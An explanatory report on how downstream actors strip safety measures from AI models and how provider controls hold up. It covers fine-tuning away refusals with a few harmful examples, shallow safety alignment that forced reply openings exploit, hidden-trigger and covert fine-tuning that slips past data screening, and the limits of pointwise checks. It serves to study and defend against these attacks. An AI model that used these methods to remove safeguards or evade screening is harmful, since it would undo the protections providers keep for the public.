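# How downstream actors get around AI model safeguards, and which controls resist them

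## What safeguards are and who can get around them

Safeguards on an AI model are measures meant to prevent its harmful use. The organisation that trains a large language model usually teaches it to decline certain requests, places filters between the model and its users, and sets terms of use. Most users had no part in training the model. They reach it through a website, a programming interface or a copy on their own machines, and some change it before using it or passing it on. How much of the original protection still applies depends mostly on what they received.

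### From developer to end user

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes a supply chain that begins with companies selling computing power and data. An upstream developer, such as OpenAI, Meta or Alibaba, uses both to train a model, then releases it or offers access to it. Among hosting companies, Hugging Face runs a public repository of downloadable models, while Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock run models on their own servers for paying customers. A business customer builds the model into a product, such as an assistant for a bank's clients. A modifier retrains or otherwise alters the model before it goes into a product. The end user comes last and may not know whose model they are using.

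A downstream actor is anyone who receives a model's weights or access to it and then uses, modifies or redistributes it. One company can have several roles. OpenAI, for example, both trains models and runs a store for applications built on them. Williams and colleagues estimate that thousands of actors modify models. By early 2025 Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many apparently altered versions of earlier ones.

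Most people who modify models have ordinary reasons for doing so. Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors* describes how Nous Research, a laboratory in Texas, retrained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to stop it repeating Chinese state positions. On the laboratory's own evaluation, the share of answers containing propaganda fell from 22% to 1%. Its researchers reported that the model kept its other abilities and called the cost insignificant compared with that of the original training. The laboratory was not trying to cause harm, but it cheaply replaced behaviour that Alibaba had trained into the model, and refusals of dangerous requests are also trained in.

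### Weights, fine-tuning and access

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. A large model has billions of them. Anyone with the weights file and suitable hardware can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes that file for anyone to download, run and change.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller dataset. It typically costs less than 1% of the original training, according to Davidson and colleagues, as cited by Williams and colleagues. Low-rank fine-tuning is cheaper still. A model stores its weights in large tables, and this method leaves each table W unchanged and trains two thin tables, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. For example, a W with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns contains a million numbers. If B is 1,000 by 10 and A is 10 by 1,000, they contain 20,000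 numbers in total, so only 2% as many need training. Whoever trains B and A can share them as a small separate file.

Low-rank fine-tuning takes less compute than retraining all of a model's weights, and the resulting answers are almost as harmful. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned 21 open-weight models on harmful data and scored the harmfulness of their answers from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.81 after low-rank fine-tuning and 0.82 after retraining all the weights.

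A provider can instead keep the weights and offer access through an API, or application programming interface, which lets a customer's software send text to a model on the provider's servers and receive the reply. *Structured access* (2022), an early paper in favor of this arrangement, bases its argument on the fact that the user never possesses the model. The provider can therefore watch what customers send, cap the number of queries and give different customers different levels of access.

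A fine-tuning service also lets the customer upload training data. The provider trains an altered copy of the model on that data and runs it, so the weights never leave the provider's servers. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that the provider can therefore supervise the training and filter the data, which no one can do for a downloaded model.

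A hosting company can keep fine-tuning access open after the upstream developer has begun to withdraw it. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI closed its own fine-tuning service in July 2026 to organisations that had not recently used a fine-tuned model, and existing customers cannot start new training after 6 January 2027. But Microsoft told its current customers that they could continue training two of the same models, in a Foundry blog post titled *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026).

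### Safeguards in the weights, around the model and on paper

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* covers only technical measures and groups them by purpose: keeping dangerous people out of a system, stopping those who get in from obtaining harmful behaviour from it, and keeping both defences effective over time. Who can get around a safeguard depends more on where it sits than on its purpose.

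Some safeguards are built into a model's weights. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests, but it usually doesn't remove the knowledge needed to answer them. Developers can also remove hazardous material from the training data, so that the model may have little hazardous information to provide even when it complies.

Other safeguards sit around the model. Filters block dangerous requests or replies, monitoring looks for suspicious patterns of use, and identity checks establish who the customer is. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, distinguishes the model (the trained network and its weights) from the system created when someone integrates it for use. Filters and checks belong to the system, and someone who downloads a model is not obliged to run them.

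The remaining safeguards are licences, usage policies and laws. They forbid actions but don't physically prevent them, so how well they work depends on whether someone notices a breach and can act on it.

| Level of access | In the weights | Around the model | On paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Bind, though clever prompts may get past refusals | Bind | Bind; the provider can close the account |
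| API | Bind, with the same weakness | The provider's bind; the customer controls any it adds itself | Bind; the provider can cut off access |
| Fine-tuning service | The customer's training can weaken refusals or add knowledge | Bind, and can include checks on the training data | Bind; the provider can cut off access |
| Full weights | The user can remove refusals; missing knowledge holds until someone supplies it | Bind only if the user chooses to run them | Apply in law, but nobody can switch off the copy |

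A safeguard around the model restricts only people who reach the model through the safeguard's operator. A bank's filter, for example, restricts the bank's clients but not the bank itself. Open-weight models can also have such safeguards. Someone who uses one through a hosting company's servers is subject to that company's filters and account rules, but can avoid them by downloading the model.

Customers of a fine-tuning service can change the behavior trained into a model's weights, so the provider has to rely on the checks around the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work by Zhan and colleagues, who removed the trained protections of a closed model through its fine-tuning service. According to the same survey, removal is far cheaper, and irreversible, once weights are public. A provider can delete an abusive fine-tuned copy that it discovers on its own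 servers, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) finds no reliable way to stop people using and sharing copies they have already downloaded.

Legal terms do little to fill that gap. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, and when allegations of such use emerged, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concluded that legal terms give little practical security once a model is released. That goes a little too far for companies with assets and reputations to lose, which have reason to respect a licence, but it is fair for anonymous users and those outside the licensor's legal reach.

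### When an attacker has something to hide

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can train it on openly harmful material on their own machine, where no provider inspects the data. Several of the methods Hossain and colleagues tested came from research on disguised attacks, but they ran these methods on entirely harmful data because an attacker with the weights gains nothing from disguise.

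By contrast, the provider of a fine-tuning service may inspect the data a customer uploads, test the finished model and monitor how the customer uses it. Covert fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards while making the data and the resulting model look harmless to those checks. Halawi and colleagues demonstrated it in 2024 on OpenAI's GPT-4, and Williams and colleagues note that the attack got past both inspection of the dataset and classifiers on the model's inputs and outputs. Malicious customers have little reason to hide what they are doing if the provider restricts nothing. Casper and colleagues observe that a developer may offer fine-tuning with unrestricted data as a trial before releasing the weights, to see what misuse looks like.

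Someone who downloads and modifies a model may still need to hide the changes if they want to pass it on. A host may remove models that break its content policy, an outside evaluator may test the model before a customer buys it, and a regulator may ask whether the changes created new legal duties. How much the modifier must hide depends on how closely these parties can examine the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access for evaluators. With black-box access, an evaluator sees only the model's test outputs, and so would miss harmful behaviour that appears only under untested conditions. With white-box access, an evaluator can also inspect the model's internals, but may not recognise what is there.

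At present many modifiers do not hide that they have removed a model's safeguards. In the autumn of 2026 the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. Hugging Face replied that it moderates continuously and that a model without refusals is not necessarily harmful. Other modifiers weaken refusals without knowing it, since fine-tuning on harmless data can have that effect.

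### How to read the measurements

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers under a given attack. If testers make 200 requests and the model answers 150, the rate is 75%. Testers may count any reply that is not a refusal, or only a detailed one, and they may allow one attempt at each request or many. These choices affect the rate, but a headline number leaves them out. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), drawing on Chouldechova and colleagues, distinguishes two reasons why rates can disagree. The first is that they measure different things, for example whether an attack works on the first try or whether it ever works. The second is that one evaluator has measured the same behaviour badly, which is the only one of the two problems that more accurate scoring fixes.

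The matching measure for detectors, such as filters and screens on training data, is the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the detector wrongly flags. It is needed because a detector that flagged everything would catch every attack but be useless. Since most customers are harmless, even a low rate can produce many more false alarms than real detections, and a provider that cannot review them all will be tempted to loosen the detector.

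The third measure is retained capability, or whether the altered model is still competent. Hossain and colleagues count tampering as successful only if the model complies with more harmful requests and loses at most a tenth of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They set this limit because searching only for the most harmful-looking result can produce a model that is compliant but close to useless. When they ran such a search without the limit, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

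Prompts that get past refusals can also make a model less accurate, and *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures this loss. Let U be the model's accuracy before refusal training, and V its accuracy on the questions it answers under attack. The tax is (U − V) / U, the fraction of the original accuracy lost. Because V covers only answered questions, the tax is separate from the attack's success rate, and both can be high.

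### Removing a refusal and adding a capability

An attacker can remove a refusal by changing how the model responds, which gives access to what the model could already do. Adding a capability means teaching or equipping the model to do something it could not do before, which requires suitable data, expertise and often a lot of computing power.

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested what an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars could do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the model not to refuse brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to 0% while preserving its performance on general tests. The researchers then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

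The biology results show why refusal and skill need separate measurement. On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. After both kinds of training, it scored above the human expert baseline. Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains across their biology tests partly to the missing refusals and partly to new skill, so the jump from zero greatly overstates what the model learned. The model remained worse than the experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that task. This result covers one model in one year and does not show that capability is always hard to add. Davidson and colleagues found that many cheap improvements made after training, such as access to tools, raised performance on the relevant benchmarks by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would.

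The attack success rate can be quite misleading. For example, suppose testers ask two altered models 100 dangerous technical questions, and experts grade the answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 95 | 40 |
| Attack success rate | 95% | 40% |
| Answers correct and complete | 5 | 30 |

Model A's attack success rate is more than twice Model B's, yet Model B gives 30 working answers, six times as many as Model A. Even that count may overstate the harm. If an unaltered model that anyone can download already answers 28 of those questions correctly, Model B adds only two correct answers. Causing harm with a correct answer also requires someone who is able to use it.

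Published scores should be read the same way. CBS News reported that Tech Against Terrorism rated Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at 97 out of 100 for safety, and a version with its refusals removed at about 3. The drop is real, but the benchmark records only whether the model supplies an answer. It doesn't measure how much this small 2024 model knows, and the group's own report cautions that it doesn't measure anyone's ability to use the answers. Wallace and colleagues tried to measure the danger more directly by comparing gpt-oss with other open-weight models. On most of their biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

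## Why a little training undoes refusal training

In 2023 researchers from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples, for less than $0.20. The model then answered a wide range of harmful requests, including some for malware. Ten examples also undid the refusals of Meta's Llama-2-Chat. Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) summarised the results for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, and noted that OpenAI and Meta had spent heavily on safeguards that took a few cents to undo.

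The altered models complied with kinds of requests that the ten examples did not cover. Henderson and colleagues concluded that the training had removed guardrails and exposed what lay underneath. Training on popular harmless datasets also weakened refusals, but less.

### Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer's internal activity feeds the next. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that refusal in chat models depends on a small part of this activity. Removing that part makes the models answer requests they would normally decline. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found several distinct components with a shared core, so the "single direction" in the earlier title is a simplification.

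Recognising a harmful request and refusing it also seem to be separate processes. *Minionese* (2026) cites evidence from Zhao and colleagues that a model may still recognise a request as harmful when an attack makes it answer. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), the internal signs of this recognition become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer.

Fine-tuning appears to leave a model's recognition of harmful requests intact but break the link between that recognition and the reply. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on harmless data until they stopped refusing. The signal for refusing still rose through the layers, but a stronger signal for complying overtook it. Copying the final layer's activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for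 refusing.

The repair also took little data. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten examples of refusals brought the attack success rate back to 0%, and fifty were enough after training on 5,000. The models had probably kept their ability to recognize dangerous requests, since so few examples could hardly have taught it from scratch. The hazardous knowledge also survives, unless the developer kept it out of the training data.

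### The first few words decide the rest

A model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases. When they started the replies of the base model, which had no refusal training, with an apology, harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model already tended to follow an apology with a harmless reply, so a developer can make a model look mostly safe by training it to open with a refusal.

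Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment, meaning that safety training has changed the model's choices mainly over the first few tokens. To measure it, they gave the aligned model (the one with refusal training) and the base model the same harmful requests together with the beginnings of harmful answers. At each position k in the answer they compared the two models' predictions for the next token, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

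D_k = Σ_v P_k(v) · log( P_k(v) / Q_k(v) )

Here P_k(v) is the probability that the aligned model gives to token v at position k, Q_k(v) is the base model's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the predictions match and grows as they become more different. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer, and the base model gives them probabilities of 10% and 90%. If the aligned model gives them 95% and 5%, the divergence is about 2.0. If the aligned model gives them 12% and 88%, it is about 0.002.

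In both the Llama and the Gemma models that Qi and colleagues tested, the aligned model differs sharply from the base model over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. Once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model continues it much as the base model would. Anyone who controls how the reply begins can exploit this, including everyone who holds the weights. The attack success rate against Llama-2-7B-Chat was 42.1% with five tokens of a harmful answer already in place and 57.0% with forty.

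Part of the cause is that when people write example refusals for training, they don't begin with half a harmful answer and then switch to refusing. Training that scores the model's own replies has a similar gap, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening to penalise.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical explanation. A training step changes a model little on tokens it already predicts correctly and confidently. After "I cannot", the base model can easily predict the rest of a refusal, so refusal training mostly changes the opening. Their proof assumes that confidence in the later tokens approaches certainty. In their measurements, it rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5, which would weaken the training signal from later tokens without eliminating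 it.

Fine-tuning then reverses the change in the same place, the first few tokens. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, its predictions changed most at those tokens, and six weight updates raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

### Harmless training and the problem of intent

Training on harmless data can disturb the same tokens. A chat model learns to begin ordinary replies with a pleasantry, while the replies in a dataset of summaries or database queries start with the answer. Qi and colleagues suggest that this mismatch produces unusually large changes at the start of the reply, and that these changes also alter how refusals begin. Training on two harmless datasets eventually raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate from 1.5% to 14.9% and 25.5%. Nearly nine-tenths of each rise came in the first ten of more than 600 updates, which is consistent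 with their explanation.

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) argues instead that the updates that improve a task point in the opposite direction to those that preserve safety. Guo and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by picking harmless examples that minimized this conflict. The attack success rate still exceeded 52% in every case. For one version of the model it was 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for randomly chosen examples, so conflict can worsen the damage but isn't needed to cause it.

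Newer models have the same problem. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned both of their models as released, and again after extra safety training on 10,000 examples. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | Before | 100 harmless examples, all weights | 100 harmless examples, low-rank | 5,000 harmless examples, low-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
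| Llama-3.1-8B, extra safety training | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, extra safety training | 0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

Low-rank fine-tuning did much less harm at first, but Hossain and colleagues' results showed that it offers no such protection when the training data are harmful. The Llama result also deserves somewhat less weight, because training all the weights on 100 examples lowered the released model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about a fifth, so the damage went well beyond its refusals. Qwen's score fell by only about 6%. Both models are small by current standards, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether the largest models behave the same way.

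A provider can therefore infer little about a customer's intent from weakened refusals in the model they trained. Suppose attackers made 10 of 1,000 fine-tuned models. If all 10 fail a refusal test, and so do a fifth of the other 990 (198 models), fewer than 5% of the 208 failures are attacks. The provider has good reason to repair or withhold all 208 models but very little reason to accuse any particular customer, and a real attacker can plausibly claim the damage was accidental.

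Even a large loss of refusal training need not come from data that an inspector would recognise as harmful. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a judge model score the harmfulness of replies from 1 to 5. Retraining all the weights of Qwen3-1.7B on 100 school mathematics problems raised its score from 1.24 to 3.42, while openly harmful data raised it to 3.98. The gap was much wider on Llama-3.2-3B, where the mathematics problems produced a score of 1.38 and the openly harmful data 4.51. But data that merely looked benign produced scores between 3.65 and 3.82 on that model.

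Henderson and colleagues give the example of an honest customer who adapts a model for a school app and removes its safety measures without noticing. They recommend that providers warn customers that fine-tuning may remove the original guardrails.

### Holding the first tokens in place

If the damage starts in the opening tokens, a provider could try to keep those tokens stable while letting the rest of the reply change. Qi and colleagues designed a training objective to do this. Let p_t be the probability that the model in training gives to the t-th token of an example reply, and q_t the probability that the original aligned model gives to the same token. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises −Σ log p_t, which simply pushes every p_t upwards. The constrained objective instead minimises

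−Σ_t (2/β_t) · log σ( β_t · log(p_t / q_t) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β_t sets how strictly the objective holds position t. Its effect is easiest to see in the size of the updates. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, each token's push on the weights is multiplied by

w_t = 2 / (1 + (p_t / q_t)^β_t)

At the start of training p_t equals q_t, so w_t is 1 and the two methods behave identically. If training has made a token ten times as likely as it was in the original model, w_t is about 0.02 with β_t = 2, which nearly stops learning at that position, and about 0.89 with β_t = 0.1, which lets learning continue. Qi and colleagues set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, in per cent, were as follows.

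| Fine-tuning data | Attack success rate before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After constrained fine-tuning | Task score, ordinary / constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful examples | 1.5 | 88.9 | 4.6 | – |
| Harmful only when a hidden trigger is present | 1.7 | 90.9 | 10.9 | – |
| Conversation summaries | 1.5 | 23.4 | 3.2 | 51.7 / 50.1 |
| Database queries | 1.5 | 15.4 | 3.2 | 99.1 / 98.5 |
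| School mathematics | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 41.7 / 37.4 |

Tests of a uniform constraint gave further evidence that position matters. A weak constraint everywhere (β = 0.1) left the attack success rate at 86.2% after training on openly harmful examples. A strong one everywhere (β = 2) cut it to 0.5%, but the model barely learned mathematics, scoring 2.1%. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) describes the same trade-off among methods that keep a model close to its original behaviour. Weak versions fail against deliberate attacks, and strong ones interfere with the customer's task.

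However, the main results depend on keeping the first few updates small. Qi and colleagues did this because w_t begins at 1, so those updates can weaken the model's refusals before the constraint takes effect. Without small early updates, the constrained model's attack success rate after training on openly harmful examples was 29.1% instead of 4.6%. After training on the harmless summaries, ordinary fine-tuning with small early updates had a rate of 3.8%, almost as low as the full method's 3.2%. A provider worried mainly about accidental damage could therefore get much of the benefit from small early updates alone.

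Only the operator of a fine-tuning service can impose this objective on customers, and even then it doesn't stop every attack. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites a covert attack by Kazdan and colleagues that got past defences that act only on the first tokens of a reply.

### Would deeper safety training hold?

Qi and colleagues tried to make the alignment deeper. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on replies that begin harmfully and then break off into a refusal, so that it would learn to recover from a bad start. After this training, the model diverged more from the base model at later tokens. When forty tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, the attack success rate was 4.5%, down from 57.0%.

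Depth seems to help only modestly against someone who deliberately trains the model to misbehave. After ordinary fine-tuning on openly harmful examples, the deepened model's attack success rate was 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original. With the hidden trigger, it was 80.0%, compared with 90.9%. Depth seems to help a good deal with manipulated openings and with safety lost accidentally through training on harmless data. After fine-tuning on conversation summaries, the deepened model's rate was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original.

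Later methods have produced deeper changes. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports about three times as much suppression of unsafe tokens across the reply as a standard method, and better resistance to forced openings. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), training that draws on the model's own reasoning kept the divergence high throughout the response to harmful requests. Both results support the idea that shallowness comes from how developers train language models and isn't a fixed property of them. But Lyu and colleagues doubt that depth is quite the right target. A model tends to continue whatever it has begun, at any point in a reply, so they argue that it must learn to break off harmful content wherever it starts.

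Other researchers think that fine-tuning would defeat deeper training as well. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) describes an effect called elasticity, in which a model tends, after a small disturbance, to keep the behaviour it learned from its largest dataset and lose what it learned from smaller ones. Because pretraining data vastly outnumber safety examples, the model loses its refusals first. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends this idea to predict that more thoroughly aligned models revert faster, because training has moved them further from the state they would settle into.

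The evidence for that prediction is mixed. Guo and colleagues also tested versions of their models with only 256 extra safety examples. Of the four models given either a large or small amount of extra safety training, three ended up less safe than the released versions after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, despite having started at 0%. But those tests varied the amount of safety data, and more data doesn't necessarily mean that the training affects later parts of the reply. Qi and colleagues' deepened model, which did change at later tokens, ended up safer than the original in all their tests with ordinary fine-tuning.

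Springer and colleagues offer the most pessimistic argument. They suppose that safety depends on a few directions in the space of possible weights, along which small movements do great damage. Training for an unrelated task may avoid those directions at first, but its path curves toward them. Under their assumptions, movement into the sensitive directions grows with the square of training time t, and the damage grows with the square of that movement, so the loss of safety grows as t⁴. Doubling the length of a short training run would multiply the damage by about sixteen. Longer or deeper refusal training would not remove the curvature that causes the drift.

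That result applies to early training, and only if the curve bends towards the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues confirmed that the sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, but calculating the bend would have taken too much computation. They used a simpler measure, how far the weights had moved in those directions. It generally separated dangerous datasets from safe ones when they retrained all the weights, but did so much less clearly for low-rank fine-tuning. In their results, low-rank fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-3B on two harmless datasets barely changed its harmfulness score, which was 1.11 before and 1.10 after. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that degradation is unavoidable.

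## Screening in fine-tuning services and its limits

Even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals, so a provider that lets customers fine-tune its models needs to check the results. Providers typically screen the data before training, test the model afterwards and filter its inputs and outputs once it is in use. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes all of these as pointwise checks, which judge each training example or conversation on its own.

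### From upload to deployment

In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the customer uploads a file of examples, each pairing a prompt with the reply the model should learn to give. OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and suggests starting with fifty. In 2023, ten harmful examples were enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, so a small file can do as much damage as a large one. Files can also be far too large for staff to read. Google Cloud accepts up to ten million text examples for some Gemini models, so the screening has to be automatic.

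The provider checks the data before training begins. According to *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, Microsoft looks for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds any of these above a set severity, the job fails and the customer receives a message naming the categories. This check covers the text of the examples but not the model they will produce, so it can catch data that teach harmful behaviour only if the data also look harmful.

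Data checks have less to examine in reinforcement fine-tuning. The customer supplies prompts and a grader, which is a program or another model that scores the replies, and training favours replies with high scores. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that its customers can use versions of GPT-4.1 as graders. A reinforcement fine-tuning job may contain no example replies, so the provider has to examine the grader as well as the prompts to know what the model is being trained to do.

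During training, which takes minutes or hours, OpenAI saves a usable copy of the model (a checkpoint) after each pass through the data and keeps the last three. Refusal rates can drop sharply within a few updates, so one checkpoint may be much less safe than another, and testing only the final model would not reveal this.

Providers next test the trained model. The safety section of OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. Each has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many test cases fail in any category. None of the 13 is specific to biological weapons or cyberattacks, so those would have to fall under broad categories such as "illicit" or "advice". Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and scores them for the same four kinds of harm it looks for in the data. Its customers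 cannot change the thresholds.

A test like this measures how the model replies to prompts the provider chose. Relying on it means assuming that the model will behave the same way with real users, which is false for a model trained to misbehave only when a hidden trigger appears. The result also depends partly on chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 checkpoints, made from two base models and two datasets. Safety scores shifted, often substantially, with the random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training) and with how much randomness the testers allowed in the replies.

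Suppose a provider tests each model on 200 prompts and blocks it if more than 5% of the replies are harmful. A model that gives harmful replies 6% of the time should fail, but it will pass about a third of the time by chance. If a customer submits three such models, there is about a 70% chance that at least one passes. The provider can reduce this problem by using more prompts and counting how often a customer resubmits a failed job.

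Once the model is in use, the provider can filter prompts and replies. This covers real use, but it can catch only exchanges whose text is recognisably harmful. Microsoft blocks any prompt or reply that exceeds a severity threshold, though customers can adjust these filters. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, may also run its classifiers on fine-tuned models, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. It looks for recurring behaviour across exchanges as well as checking each one, and it can suspend customers who break its terms.

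The closest monitoring tends to apply to models that customers cannot fine-tune. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a system that sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. OpenAI warns organisations that repeatedly exceed a high threshold and cuts off those that continue, usually after seven days. But in November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, listed only versions of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, not GPT-5, as OpenAI models that customers could fine-tune.

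Amazon makes a similar distinction. According to the European Sovereign Cloud edition of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, with a temporary exception for some enterprise customers. Its retention rule for OpenAI models exempts the gpt-oss models, which Bedrock customers can fine-tune.

Offering only weaker models for fine-tuning is itself a safeguard, because a customer gains less by removing a weaker model's refusals. Google was an exception in the Institute's comparison because it let customers tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the Institute treated as Google's flagship.

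### When harmless jobs fail

Some customers complain that these checks reject legitimate work. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that OpenAI had rejected a training file as unsafe although it contained no forbidden topics. In another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model for planning data analyses had failed, although an earlier run with the same dataset, seed and settings had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to keep this from happening again.

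Other legitimate jobs also need harmful text. A classifier meant to recognise violent messages, for example, has to be trained on them. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025), a Microsoft customer, reported that the data check had stopped such a job and flagged 70 items for violence. Her organisation already had permission to adjust the filters on its deployed models and wanted the same freedom for training data. A screen that flags violent text regardless of what the model is learning to do with it will block people who build safeguards as well as people who want to remove them.

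These are individual complaints, so they can't establish a false positive rate, but they show why a provider can't simply tighten its data check until nothing harmful gets through.

### Which services are open now

OpenAI began winding down its self-serve fine-tuning service on 7 May 2026, when it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one. It will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers in January 2027. OpenAI gave no safety reason in its notice, so the closure is not evidence that the company found its screening inadequate. Customers' existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 and o4-mini will stop running on 23 October 2026.

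Microsoft, by contrast, made o4-mini training available from at least 13 regions in April 2026, and it plans to keep running customers' fine-tuned copies of one version of GPT-4o until the end of March 2027.

According to AWS, Amazon Bedrock offers fine-tuning of Amazon's Nova models and of Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. In February 2026, Bedrock extended reinforcement fine-tuning to gpt-oss and Qwen models (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs*, 2026). A month later, AWS added reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 open-weight models to another service, SageMaker AI (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026).

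AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* lists an error message for jobs whose materials may conflict with Anthropic's licence terms. AWS also tests the replies of trained models and may bill the customer for a job that fails because those replies break the developer's terms. Microsoft does not charge for jobs that fail its safety checks. Charging for failed jobs makes repeated attempts more expensive, but it also penalises honest customers whose harmless data happened to weaken the model's refusals.

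Google has continued to offer tuning of newer models, and its *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* shows how to tune Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google's general tuning guide from late 2025 covers dataset limits and how to measure the tuned model's quality, but describes no safety test. The Future of Life Institute recorded that Google had safety mitigations in place, citing Google's page on safety settings, so Google may well run checks that the guide leaves out.

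Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, gives customers much more control through its service, Tinker, which uses low-rank fine-tuning and lets customers direct individual training steps from their own code (InfoQ, 2025). In December 2025, Tinker opened to everyone and added support for Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Customers can also query a model while it is still training. A provider that receives data step by step may not have a complete dataset to inspect before training starts, so it would have to check the data as they arrive.

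Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* allows the company to monitor customers' data and use but does not require it to. The company can suspend customers who break its rules. It may also let customers download the weights of certain open models, including versions they have modified, after which the only restrictions are contractual. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, updated in July 2026, sets conditions for using model weights the company makes available, including modified versions.

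Screening fine-tuning jobs protects less when the model is open-weight than when it is closed. If AWS rejects a job on a small Qwen model, the customer can download the model and train it elsewhere. Screening matters more for an open-weight model as large as Kimi K2, because few people have the hardware to train it themselves.

### What pointwise checks cannot see

*Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a dataset of individually harmless examples could make GPT-4 act on harmful instructions 99% of the time while evading dataset inspection, safety evaluations, and input and output classifiers. *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) argued that any defence that looks for individually harmful training examples or conversations is limited in principle.

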